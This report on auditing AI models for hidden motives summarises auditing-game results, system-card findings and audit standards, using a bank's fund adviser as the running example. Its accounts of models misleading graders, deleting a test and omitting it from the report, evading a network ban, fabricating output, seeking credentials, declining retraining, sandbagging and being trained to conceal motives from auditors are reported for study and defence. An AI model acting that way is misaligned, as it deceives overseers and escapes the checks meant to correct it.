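The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set its instructions, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

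| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answers for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results of a separate automated test program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format, where its training to conceal its motive may have less influence. The helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. Without the helper, the auditor had to write its own inputs, and the three prompting tools did no better than chat.

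White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same concealment training, it stayed at about 34%. On models that received the stronger concealment training, the auditor's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

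The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training. On the hardest type, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. Comparing weights showed the same gap between models trained on documents and models trained on conversations. More generally, a model that tries to deceive its auditors can produce misleading results in both black-box and white-box tests.

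For an adviser fine-tuned on client conversations, the lower figures are the safer guide. Suppose the bank starts with a 10% suspicion that its adviser has a hidden motive, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 22.2% of such motives, a clean result leaves a probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times (1 - 0.222)}{0.1 \times (1 - 0.222) + 0.9} \approx 0.08$$

The estimated probability of a hidden motive falls only slightly, from 10% to 8%. It falls to 1.5% with text completion on the easiest models, where the success rate was 86.6%.

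Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 British auditing game in which the planted flaw was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. The auditors could not identify the sandbagging models with black-box access alone.

### Why good evidence went unused

Some tools helped far more in particular cases than they did on average. One AuditBench behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the target expressed only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of the easiest models, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government led the auditor to question the target about AI policy until the bias showed. The auditor did even better with other tools, succeeding 14 times with an activation oracle and 15 times with each of two helper-assisted prompting tools.

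In other cases, the auditor failed even though a tool produced relevant evidence. Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered text completion without the helper, the auditor did not try it in two thirds of runs.

Tools could also distract the auditor from a method that was working. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor pursued the false confessions. With results from the separate test program, the auditor found one behaviour, deferring to users, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found another, a concern for animal welfare that made the target withhold information, in 37 runs instead of 60. Auditors that had read the program's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those that had not.

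The remaining difficulty was forming the right hypothesis from the evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong clue, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor also misread black-box evidence. Summaries of another target's conversations explicitly described its growing enthusiasm, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

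Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor, and it was a small model even then. A stronger auditor would probably miss less of the evidence that the tools produce. That would raise the success rates of both white-box and black-box tools, so it wouldn't necessarily change their ranking. A bank can catch more of the evidence now by having someone who knows the business read each tool's raw output, since a specialist in fund sales may recognise a pattern that a general-purpose auditor overlooks.

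### When a model gives a false explanation

The usefulness of a white-box tool also depends on how much the model reveals when asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. A third of the models learned to give a true explanation of their rule, a third to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third to give none.

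An automated auditor saw ten of the model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then had to predict its decisions on 90 more cases. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation | Honest | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| The best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
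| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When the model was honest, asking it worked better than any white-box tool. When its explanation was false, asking was slightly worse than having only the ten decisions, and the *gradient* methods did best. A gradient measures how strongly a tiny change in the input would affect the output. In its simplest form, the score for a fact $f$ is

$$s_f = \sum_{t \in f} \left\lVert \frac{\partial\,(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

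Here $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the model's scores for the two answers, and $e_t$ is the list of numbers the model first uses to represent word fragment $t$. A fact scores high if small changes to its numbers would push the model toward the other answer.

Gradients worked because they responded to whether the hidden rule used a fact. This difference accounted for about 56% of the variation in the best method's scores, but 2% or less for SAE features and for a tool that reads likely words from the activations. The last two mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, which the auditor could already see.

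The gain of 3 to 5 points is modest. The best gradient method was about 10 points ahead when the auditor saw only three decisions, but the lead shrank as the auditor saw more. A bank's auditor can run thousands of matched pairs, so gradients will help most where a case takes a lot of work to construct or nobody knows which detail to vary. A real file is also messier than ten labelled facts, and a motive such as favouring a sponsor may not correspond to any single fact.

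### The same behaviour, harder to find

Some AuditBench models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than others, which could explain part of the difference in success rates. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of this variation in strength. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

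The quirks were still much easier to find in some models than in others. Of the four white-box tools the researchers tried, activation oracles gave the clearest comparison. With them, an automated auditor identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly. The researchers then trained 96 further models on those models' answers, a process called *distillation*, and matched how often the original and distilled models showed the quirk. In the distilled models, the auditor's success rate fell to 16.3%.

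Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts for model organisms have an unnatural style that leaves its own mark on a model's activations. A student model trained on its teacher's ordinary answers doesn't pick up that mark. If this is right, some of the auditing tools' success on model organisms came from detecting the training method.

Another variant more closely resembled how a real model might acquire a bias. The researchers repeated the stage of one model's original training in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but altered some of the pairs to favour the quirk. Oracles identified the quirk in only 10.8% of tests on these models. A supplier that slipped a preference into its normal training would produce a similar model.

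Mixing unrelated text into the training data had no consistent effect here, although it weakened the traces that Minder and colleagues found in activation differences. In eight comparisons with oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about as hard in the other four. The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, tool and base model, so a tool that works on a planted preference in a Llama model may do badly on the same preference in a Gemma model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests the large gaps are not random noise. But the models had only about a billion weights each, and the quirks were harmless, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a commercial assistant.

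### Do planted flaws make auditing look too easy?

Critics usually say that model organisms make auditing look easier than it is. Their creators typically add one flaw through brief, narrow training at the end, while a real motive may develop gradually across many kinds of data. The lower detection rates for distilled models and for quirks added during ordinary training support this criticism. Auditors in these games also know, or have strong reason to suspect, that there is something to find.

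Zhong and colleagues argue that the criticism is a reason to take failures seriously, because a tool that can't recover a simple rule from a small model under favourable conditions is unlikely to cope with a real audit. This argument is less persuasive because planting the flaw also changes the model in other ways.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that training a model to follow a hidden rule often damages its general ability. The *Pando* models they tested had lost about a seventh of the original model's score for chat quality, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with the same hidden rules but a gentler method. Where general ability recovered most, one white-box tool also became better at finding the rule. Damage to the test models may therefore partly explain the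 tool's earlier failures.

A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from the *Lottery* collection. Two models each stated false cake facts in 71% of cases, but one had also begun to repeat itself in ordinary conversation. The tool found more words about this quirk in the model that had not.

The relationship was less consistent in 163 models that Wang and colleagues trained to have a gender bias (diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women), an age bias (recommending aggressive treatment for young patients), or a racial bias (giving Asian patients low doses). Models with the racial bias had more traces of it in their activations if they had better medical knowledge, but models with the gender bias had fewer traces if they were better at chatting. White-box tools helped an automated auditor find the racial bias, while steering toward honesty made the age bias harder to find. These are correlations,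 so they don't establish that damage to a model causes a tool to fail.

Planted flaws can make auditing look easier or harder than it is, and nobody yet knows how to correct for this. Comparisons between tools remain useful when the same tool performs best across many ways of planting a flaw. A single success rate is a poor predictor of how well an audit will work on a real model. A developer that reports one should also state how it planted the flaw and whether the test model still worked normally.

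### False alarms, and a test a bank can run

Most of these games measure how often auditors find a real flaw in a model, but few measure how often they report a flaw in a sound one. AuditBench counts a run as a success if one of ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. A bank that received ten such guesses about its AI fund adviser would have to investigate them all. Another of Anthropic's automated auditors, built for broad searches, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to review many possibly worrying transcripts.

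Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did include clean models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two clean ones. However, the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and with only two clean models, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

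A bank with access to its adviser's weights can run a more relevant test on its own auditors. It could plant a preference for an invented issuer in ten copies of the adviser, using documents, example conversations and distillation, and fine-tune ten more on balanced data. The auditors would receive all twenty in random order, without being told how many are clean. To keep the planted copies realistic, the bank can blend their weights back toward the unaltered adviser, as Wang and colleagues did:

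$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

In the medical model that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, the bias was about as strong at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, but too weak to use at $q = 0.6$. As lowering $q$ brought the model closer to the original, its medical accuracy recovered from 82% of the original's level to as much as 97%.

Even if the auditors find the invented issuer in all ten planted copies and flag none of the ten clean ones, their true detection rate could be as low as 69% and their false-alarm rate as high as 31%. The bank should record results separately for each way of planting the preference, because the auditors could always miss one method and still have a high average detection rate.

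## What the tools show in released models

Researchers in an auditing game know which flaw they planted, but when a developer inspects a model before release, nobody knows what there is to find. Anthropic has published the results of such inspections in its system cards. They describe many mismatches between what a model wrote and what its activations seemed to represent, mostly in programming tasks, but report no hidden loyalty to anyone.

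Some findings are faults rather than motives. Anthropic investigated why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's result and sometimes replied in a language the user had not written in. It traced the language switching to bad training data, which a developer can correct.

### Searching a model during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search through transcripts from the model's later training. The researchers chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activity reached the top 1% of a comparison set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Researchers read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

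This kind of cut-off flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, so the result depends on what reviewers find when they read the flagged transcripts.

By June, Anthropic was searching much more thoroughly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model that share the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted partners. During most of the later training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript. An automated investigator then applied an NLA to the worrying ones and looked for conflicts between the NLA's descriptions and the model's stated reasoning.

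Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that these searches uncovered, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for its probe scores. Doing so could have taught the model to keep its activations from setting off the probes, which would have made the probes useless for monitoring.

### Misleading a presumed grader

One of Mythos Preview's training tasks prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True", which the script never used. When Anthropic applied an early version of the NLA's verbaliser, one description of the line read "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", although the model's own text never mentioned a grader.

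In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file isn't modifying it. It then reported that the five tests passed but didn't mention the deletion. Descriptions at about 10% of the word fragments referred to a grader, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The model never wrote about a grader. This is more notable than the fact that it represented one, which is unsurprising because the instructions had mentioned a reward for passing tests.

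An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for graders and suspects its SAE was too small to learn one. An auditor with only that SAE could have noticed the misconduct but missed a possible reason for it.

Anthropic did not test whether the model's thoughts about a grader affected either action. An auditor could rerun the macro task many times, telling the model that no automated check will follow. If the false marker then became rare, the model had probably written it for the checker.

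The two cards contain other episodes of this kind:

| Model and episode | What the transcript contained | What the tools added |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview saw an answer it was not supposed to read | Reasoning about how to make its estimate look "tight but not implausibly tight" | Active features for cheating and avoiding suspicion |
| Mythos 5 evaded a ban on internet access | A command with the web address split into pieces, after reasoning that called this a check of the network | Descriptions of a trick to get past the filter |
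| Mythos 5 described an image that was missing | A detailed description with no sign of doubt | Descriptions of the content as fabricated |
| Mythos 5 ended an exhaustive search after one query | A claim that no relevant papers existed | Descriptions of a nearly exhausted text allowance, although 2.43 million word fragments remained |

In all of these cases, someone comparing the full transcript with the instructions could have caught the misconduct without a white-box tool. The tools helped find these transcripts among an enormous number of others and provided clues to why the model acted as it did.

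The reasons suggested for a model's behaviour need careful interpretation. In one simulated conversation, an investigator asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to retraining. It declined, but said it would not sabotage anything. The NLA's descriptions of the same words included "weighing sabotage" and cast the company as an adversary. Anthropic warns that the subject of the conversation could have produced these phrases even if the model had no such inclination. The model's behaviour showed no serious resistance in that conversation or in other tests.

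### What awareness of a grader changes

Anthropic then tested whether hidden awareness of a grader affects what Mythos 5 does. It divided the programming tasks used in training into groups with a high and a low risk that a model could exploit its AI grader. It measured awareness with the NLA much as in the earlier study of evaluation awareness, but also had a Claude model judge whether Mythos 5 merely assumed that a grader existed or was trying to exploit it.

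Awareness was much more common in the high-risk tasks, and almost all attempts to exploit the grader occurred there. Both became more frequent as training went on. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also showed an increase, but it flagged far fewer transcripts.

Because an NLA can invent things, the researchers checked its verdicts with probes. They built the probes from pairs of short prompts, such as "The Assistant is writing code" with and without a statement that someone will grade the code. Within high-risk tasks, the probes gave higher scores to transcripts that the NLA had marked as aware. Anthropic also tried SAEs, which again failed to measure awareness of a grader.

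The researchers then steered the model away from three directions linked to graders. As a control, they used a direction from two sentences about a train, one saying that it had arrived at the station and the other that it had left. Steering away from the grader directions made three habits less common:

- presenting minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

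The model's reward for behaviour also fell, so the graders had probably been encouraging these habits. The solutions seemed to change little, though Anthropic did not measure this.

This is better evidence than the NLA's descriptions alone, because changing the activations changed the behaviour. If an AI fund adviser's developer trained it with a similar grader, the adviser may say it has strictly followed the client's wishes because such assurances scored well in training, so a compliance officer should not count them as evidence of compliance.

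Awareness of a grader only partly explains the habits. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common but measured awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the original prompts must also have encouraged the habits. Awareness was low in transcripts of real work inside Anthropic. The whole study used a version of the model that differed in important ways from the released one, so its results may not hold for the product.

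### A feature's label can mislead

Anthropic's steering experiments on Mythos Preview produced results that the features' labels would not have predicted. In one episode, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Strengthening this feature made the model stop and refuse rather than search more. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model used ordinary methods without considering a memory search.

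Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both a risky action and disapproval of it. In some other settings, a moderate push made the bad action more likely, but a stronger push suppressed it.

Steering the model toward calm also had an unexpected effect: it made the model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it toward frustration or paranoia made such actions less likely. Calm steering probably had this effect because it made the model reason less often before acting.

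The auditor of the fund adviser should therefore steer both ways along the sponsorship direction, at several strengths. If the auditor tries only one strong push toward sponsorship, the adviser might start refusing to recommend issuer A's funds, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that sponsorship had never helped A.

### Do the models behave well because they suspect a test?

Anthropic's inspections also cover evaluation awareness, which its NLA study had measured in Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's automated safety tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, usually without any mention of it in the text. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real programming work, the rate was roughly 0.3%.

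When the researchers suppressed this awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, misbehaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Similar steering of Mythos 5 produced no dramatic changes. The tests therefore seem to make at least Mythos Preview look somewhat better than it is, but there is no sign that they conceal extreme misconduct.

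Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for it using probes, an NLA and direct questions about whether a conversation had been a test. The three methods agreed only weakly. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some of them may be poor measures. Auditors who report a rate of evaluation awareness should say which method they used.

### Who checked the findings, and what changed

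Outside checks of these models focused on what they could do. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk using published and confidential documents and its own test results. To evaluate Mythos 5 before release, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on the model through the ordinary interface and received a little extra information from Anthropic. METR did not repeat Anthropic's inspection of the models' activations in either case.

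Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment chapter for Mythos 5 with the company's internal discussions. Its review described the chapter as a fair account. Anthropic thought the review was slightly more positive than the model's own list of concerns justified. The comparison is a check for omissions, but it is not an independent audit because one Claude model was reviewing a report on another.

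The internal findings had little visible effect on release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public largely because of its skill at hacking, not because it had misled a grader. The company released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards aimed mainly at misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It did not change the training process in direct response to concerns about grader awareness, because it had seen no sign of significant harm to the model's alignment.

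These results all come from Anthropic, which has since released newer models, and they can't be assumed to hold for models from OpenAI or Google. METR's pilot study of four developers, including OpenAI and Google, gave it access to models' raw chains of thought, but these are text the models write, not a direct view of their internals. Goodfire's planned work at OpenAI concerns a model's internals. A buyer of either company's models should ask which internal tests the developer ran, whether it ran them on the released version, and whether it confirmed any finding by changing the activations.

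### Predicting ordinary behaviour

The system cards describe striking episodes that researchers selected from many. A study from August 2026 offers a more systematic test of whether the same tools explain what models ordinarily do. *Would this change your answer?* introduces a program called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE has four steps:

1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each.
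2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An automated investigator makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new answers after each one, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge checks how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that produces random numbers. The code multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds the result down, and adds 2, which gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed the range was 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers.

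The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 answers. The size of the change is

$$\Delta = \left| \frac{1}{30} - \frac{26}{30} \right| \approx 0.83$$

or 83 percentage points. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma had relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

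In another investigation, closer to a compliance problem, a model had helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight. CHIVE traced this to a system prompt instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A bank could easily give its own assistant a similar instruction without expecting that effect.

The results of these experiments served as the correct answers for the prediction test described earlier, in which a language model judged whether an edit would change the behaviour. The model could make up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 points or less.

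None of these tools helped with either audited model, Gemma-3-27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor did not change this result. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success. The predictor did take the tools' output into account. Sometimes the output revealed something useful, such as an association the audited model had memorised, but in other cases it misled the predictor or missed the relevant fact.

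### Why reading the activations did not help

The NLA named the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. For the rest, it was not necessarily wrong, but the predictor had to guess whether the detail and the behaviour were connected.

In the random-number example, a description might mention the names "max" and "min" and a range from 2 to 9. It would be equally accurate whether the names caused Gemma's arithmetic mistake or Gemma noticed them and then made an unrelated mistake. To find out which happened, someone has to change the names and see whether Gemma still makes the mistake.

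The test was also demanding because the investigator had considered even the ineffective edits promising enough to try. Those edits also concerned details that the model might well have represented, so knowing that a detail was present in the activations was little help in telling which edits worked.

The tools could observe activations but not change them. The researchers imposed this limit because a predictor that could edit the prompt or steer the model could have run something close to the real experiment. The results are therefore not evidence against steering or ablation, which an auditor is free to use.

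Read-only tools can still help auditors form a suspicion, as they have with some planted motives. In CHIVE's test, somebody had already proposed a cause, and the transcript usually contained it. But an auditor of the fund adviser may not know what to vary. If sponsorship keeps appearing in an NLA's output for conversations where no one has brought it up, the auditor has a hypothesis that wasn't in the transcript and can test it with matched pairs.

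CHIVE's thresholds also limit what a bank can conclude. Under them, the fund adviser's gap of 12 percentage points in favour of issuer A would count as no change. With 30 answers to each version of a single prompt, the margin of error on a difference can be as large as 25 points. The method is suited to finding large effects in individual prompts, but hundreds of different cases are needed to detect a small, steady bias.

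Even so, a bank could use the method now, because the method requires only the model's answers. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator, so 500 would cost about $500 to $1,000. An open-weight model produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of that cost.

### METR's review of the risk report

A buyer who reads that a developer considers its models low-risk should ask how much the internal evidence contributed to that judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely. *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the risk rating had risen from "very low" to "low".

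Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong abilities they conceal, and it expects little harm from the faults it knows about. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations. It bases this last judgment on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The white-box findings are only one part of that assessment.

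Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

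The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but requested no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. The review is therefore a useful check of Anthropic's argument, but it could not verify the underlying measurements.

METR's main reason for agreeing gives a bank little reassurance. A model may need exceptional ability to cause a catastrophe while its developer is watching, but it needs hardly any to mention issuer A's strengths before issuer B's. A model that advises on funds could therefore pose a low catastrophic risk and still favour a sponsor every day.

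### How much concerns finance or government?

Very little of this work examines the decisions a bank or public body would delegate. The white-box chapters of the two cards focus on programming, access restrictions and awareness of tests. Neither chapter analyses a loan, an investment recommendation, a benefit claim or a bid for a contract. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes tests of financial skill and political even-handedness, but these rely on the model's answers.

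In the example closest to hidden sponsorship, Anthropic told Mythos Preview, acting as a cooking assistant, to work sponsored products into its replies without disclosing the sponsorship. The verbaliser's descriptions included "Meta-evaluation context about advertising integrity", so the model may have recognised the exercise as a test of its honesty. If so, its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer.

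Another test, set at an invented credit union, covertly checked whether the model would notice signs of suicidal thoughts in a customer who wanted to add a beneficiary to an account. The model noticed them and offered details of a crisis line. The descriptions again referred to a test. Although the setting was financial, the test did not involve a financial judgment.

Anthropic's June card expands the list of ways its models might cause catastrophic harm to include undermining decisions within major governments. The August report also covers deliberately engineered misalignment, which comes closest to the problem of a planted loyalty, and argues that the risk is low. Both documents concern harm on a very large scale, so a ministry worried that a model favors one supplier's bids would need a separate investigation.

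Anthropic already has probes and NLAs for these models, so such an investigation would not need to build them. A bank or ministry that negotiates access could supply its own matched pairs and ask the company to run the tools on them, add sponsorship to the list of concepts, and steer along any direction that seems to affect the decision.

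## Deciding on deployment and checking afterwards

After an audit of its AI fund adviser, a bank must decide how far to rely on a pass or whether a failure is a false alarm. Both decisions depend on how often audits miss hidden motives and how often they flag models that have none. Bayes' rule combines these two rates with how likely the bank thought a hidden motive was before the audit.

### What a clean audit is worth

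Suppose there is a 5% chance that the adviser has a serious hidden motivation, and that auditors raise a false alarm on 10% of sound models. Both figures are assumptions, because nobody has measured either for commercial assistants. For the detection rate $d$, take the averages from the easiest and hardest types of AuditBench model, 51.3% and 22.2%. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden motivation is

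$$P(\text{motive} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05\,(1-d)}{0.05\,(1-d) + 0.95 \times 0.90}$$

With 51.3% detection this is 0.0244 / 0.8794, or about 2.8%. With 22.2% it is 0.0389 / 0.8939, or about 4.4%, hardly lower than before the audit. After an alarm, the chance is

$$P(\text{motive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.05\,d}{0.05\,d + 0.95 \times 0.10}$$

This gives 0.0257 / 0.1207, or about 21%, at the higher detection rate and 0.0111 / 0.1061, or about 10%, at the lower one. Among 1,000 such advisers, 50 would have a hidden motivation. At the higher rate, auditors would catch about 26 of them, miss about 24, and raise 95 false alarms.

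The bank's initial suspicion matters as much as the audit. If a contractor with ties to issuer A did the fine-tuning, that suspicion might start at 20%. A clean result at the higher detection rate would then lower it to about 12%.

The benchmark rates may not carry over to a real adviser. They are averages over many tools, so an auditor who picks good tools might do better. But AuditBench allowed ten guesses per run, and an auditor who reported ten suspicions to a bank would raise far more false alarms than assumed here. Real motives may also be harder to find than planted ones, and the main results of Sheshadri and colleagues come from a single base model.

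Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark provides no false-alarm rate. This is a serious gap because if auditors flagged 22.2% of sound models as well as 22.2% of flawed ones, their verdicts would not help distinguish the two. A bank that has tested its auditors on copies of its own adviser with and without planted behaviours should use the rates from that test instead, with their margins of error.

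### Combining several methods

Using several methods helps most when they fail on different models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, so nine of the safeguards add nothing.

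Audit methods probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of all hidden motivations are easy to find and half are hard, and each method finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each method then misses half overall. Multiplying the miss rates of two methods suggests that they jointly miss 25%, but the correct figure is

$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.9^2}{2} = 0.41$$

A third method lowers it only to 36.5%, because nearly all the cases the first two miss are hard for all three. AuditBench shows this pattern on its hardest models, where no tool did much better than simply chatting with the model.

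The auditor can measure the overlap on the planted copies. The useful number is how many of the copies that one method missed a second method finds:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ missed})$$

Dung and Mai advise valuing AI safety techniques that fail in different ways. They did not study auditing methods, but the advice applies to those too. Comparing weights needs no conversations, so it may complement matched pairs better than another tool for reading activations would, even if the comparison is less reliable on its own.

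Using more audit methods also produces more false alarms. If five methods each flag 10% of models without hidden motivations, independently of one another, at least one method will flag about 41% of those models. The audit report should therefore list unconfirmed flags separately from confirmed findings.

### What the audit report should contain

The people who decide on deployment will usually see only the auditor's report, so it has to let them judge the strength of the evidence. An entry for the invented fund adviser might look like this:

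| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Checksum of the weights, the bank's instructions, the search tool, and a dated copy of the fund library |
| Access | All weights and activations, but none of the original developer's training data |
| Suspicions tested | Favouring issuer A, issuer B, the bank's own funds, or the developer |
| Methods and detection rates | Matched pairs and three internal tools, which together found 7 of 10 planted preferences and flagged 1 of 10 clean copies |
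| Findings and causal evidence | A 12-point lean toward A, which fell to 2 points when the auditor removed the issuer direction and to 11 after an equal change in a random direction. Fame, past returns and sponsorship all remain possible causes |
| Not examined | Conversations in other languages, preferences that depend on a secret phrase, and the developer's general training |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends explaining each exclusion from an audit, because running out of time is different from being refused access by the developer. It also recommends that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

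They also recommend that auditors commit to their questions and criteria before seeing results, record the company's objections, and document the work well enough for another auditor to repeat the key steps. The board should receive the full report, and outsiders can receive a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

### Standards and assurance levels

No accepted standard defines what an audit for hidden motivations must include. The nearest published proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which Brundage and colleagues designed for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The costs are their own loose estimates:

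| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with outputs, chains of thought and word scores | Any intentional concealment | 300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, company records and staff | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training | 1 million or more |
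| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and training data | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with verified hardware and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if investment began soon. AAL-1 auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and AAL-2 auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. A buyer who fears the developer itself planted a loyalty would therefore need at least AAL-3. If the suspect is a contractor, a lower level may be enough, because the developer has no reason to hide the contractor's work.

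AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluators, covers independence by requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest and barring payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues want to go further and stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors, which has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. They also propose creating an official body to inspect auditors and requiring audits in public procurement.

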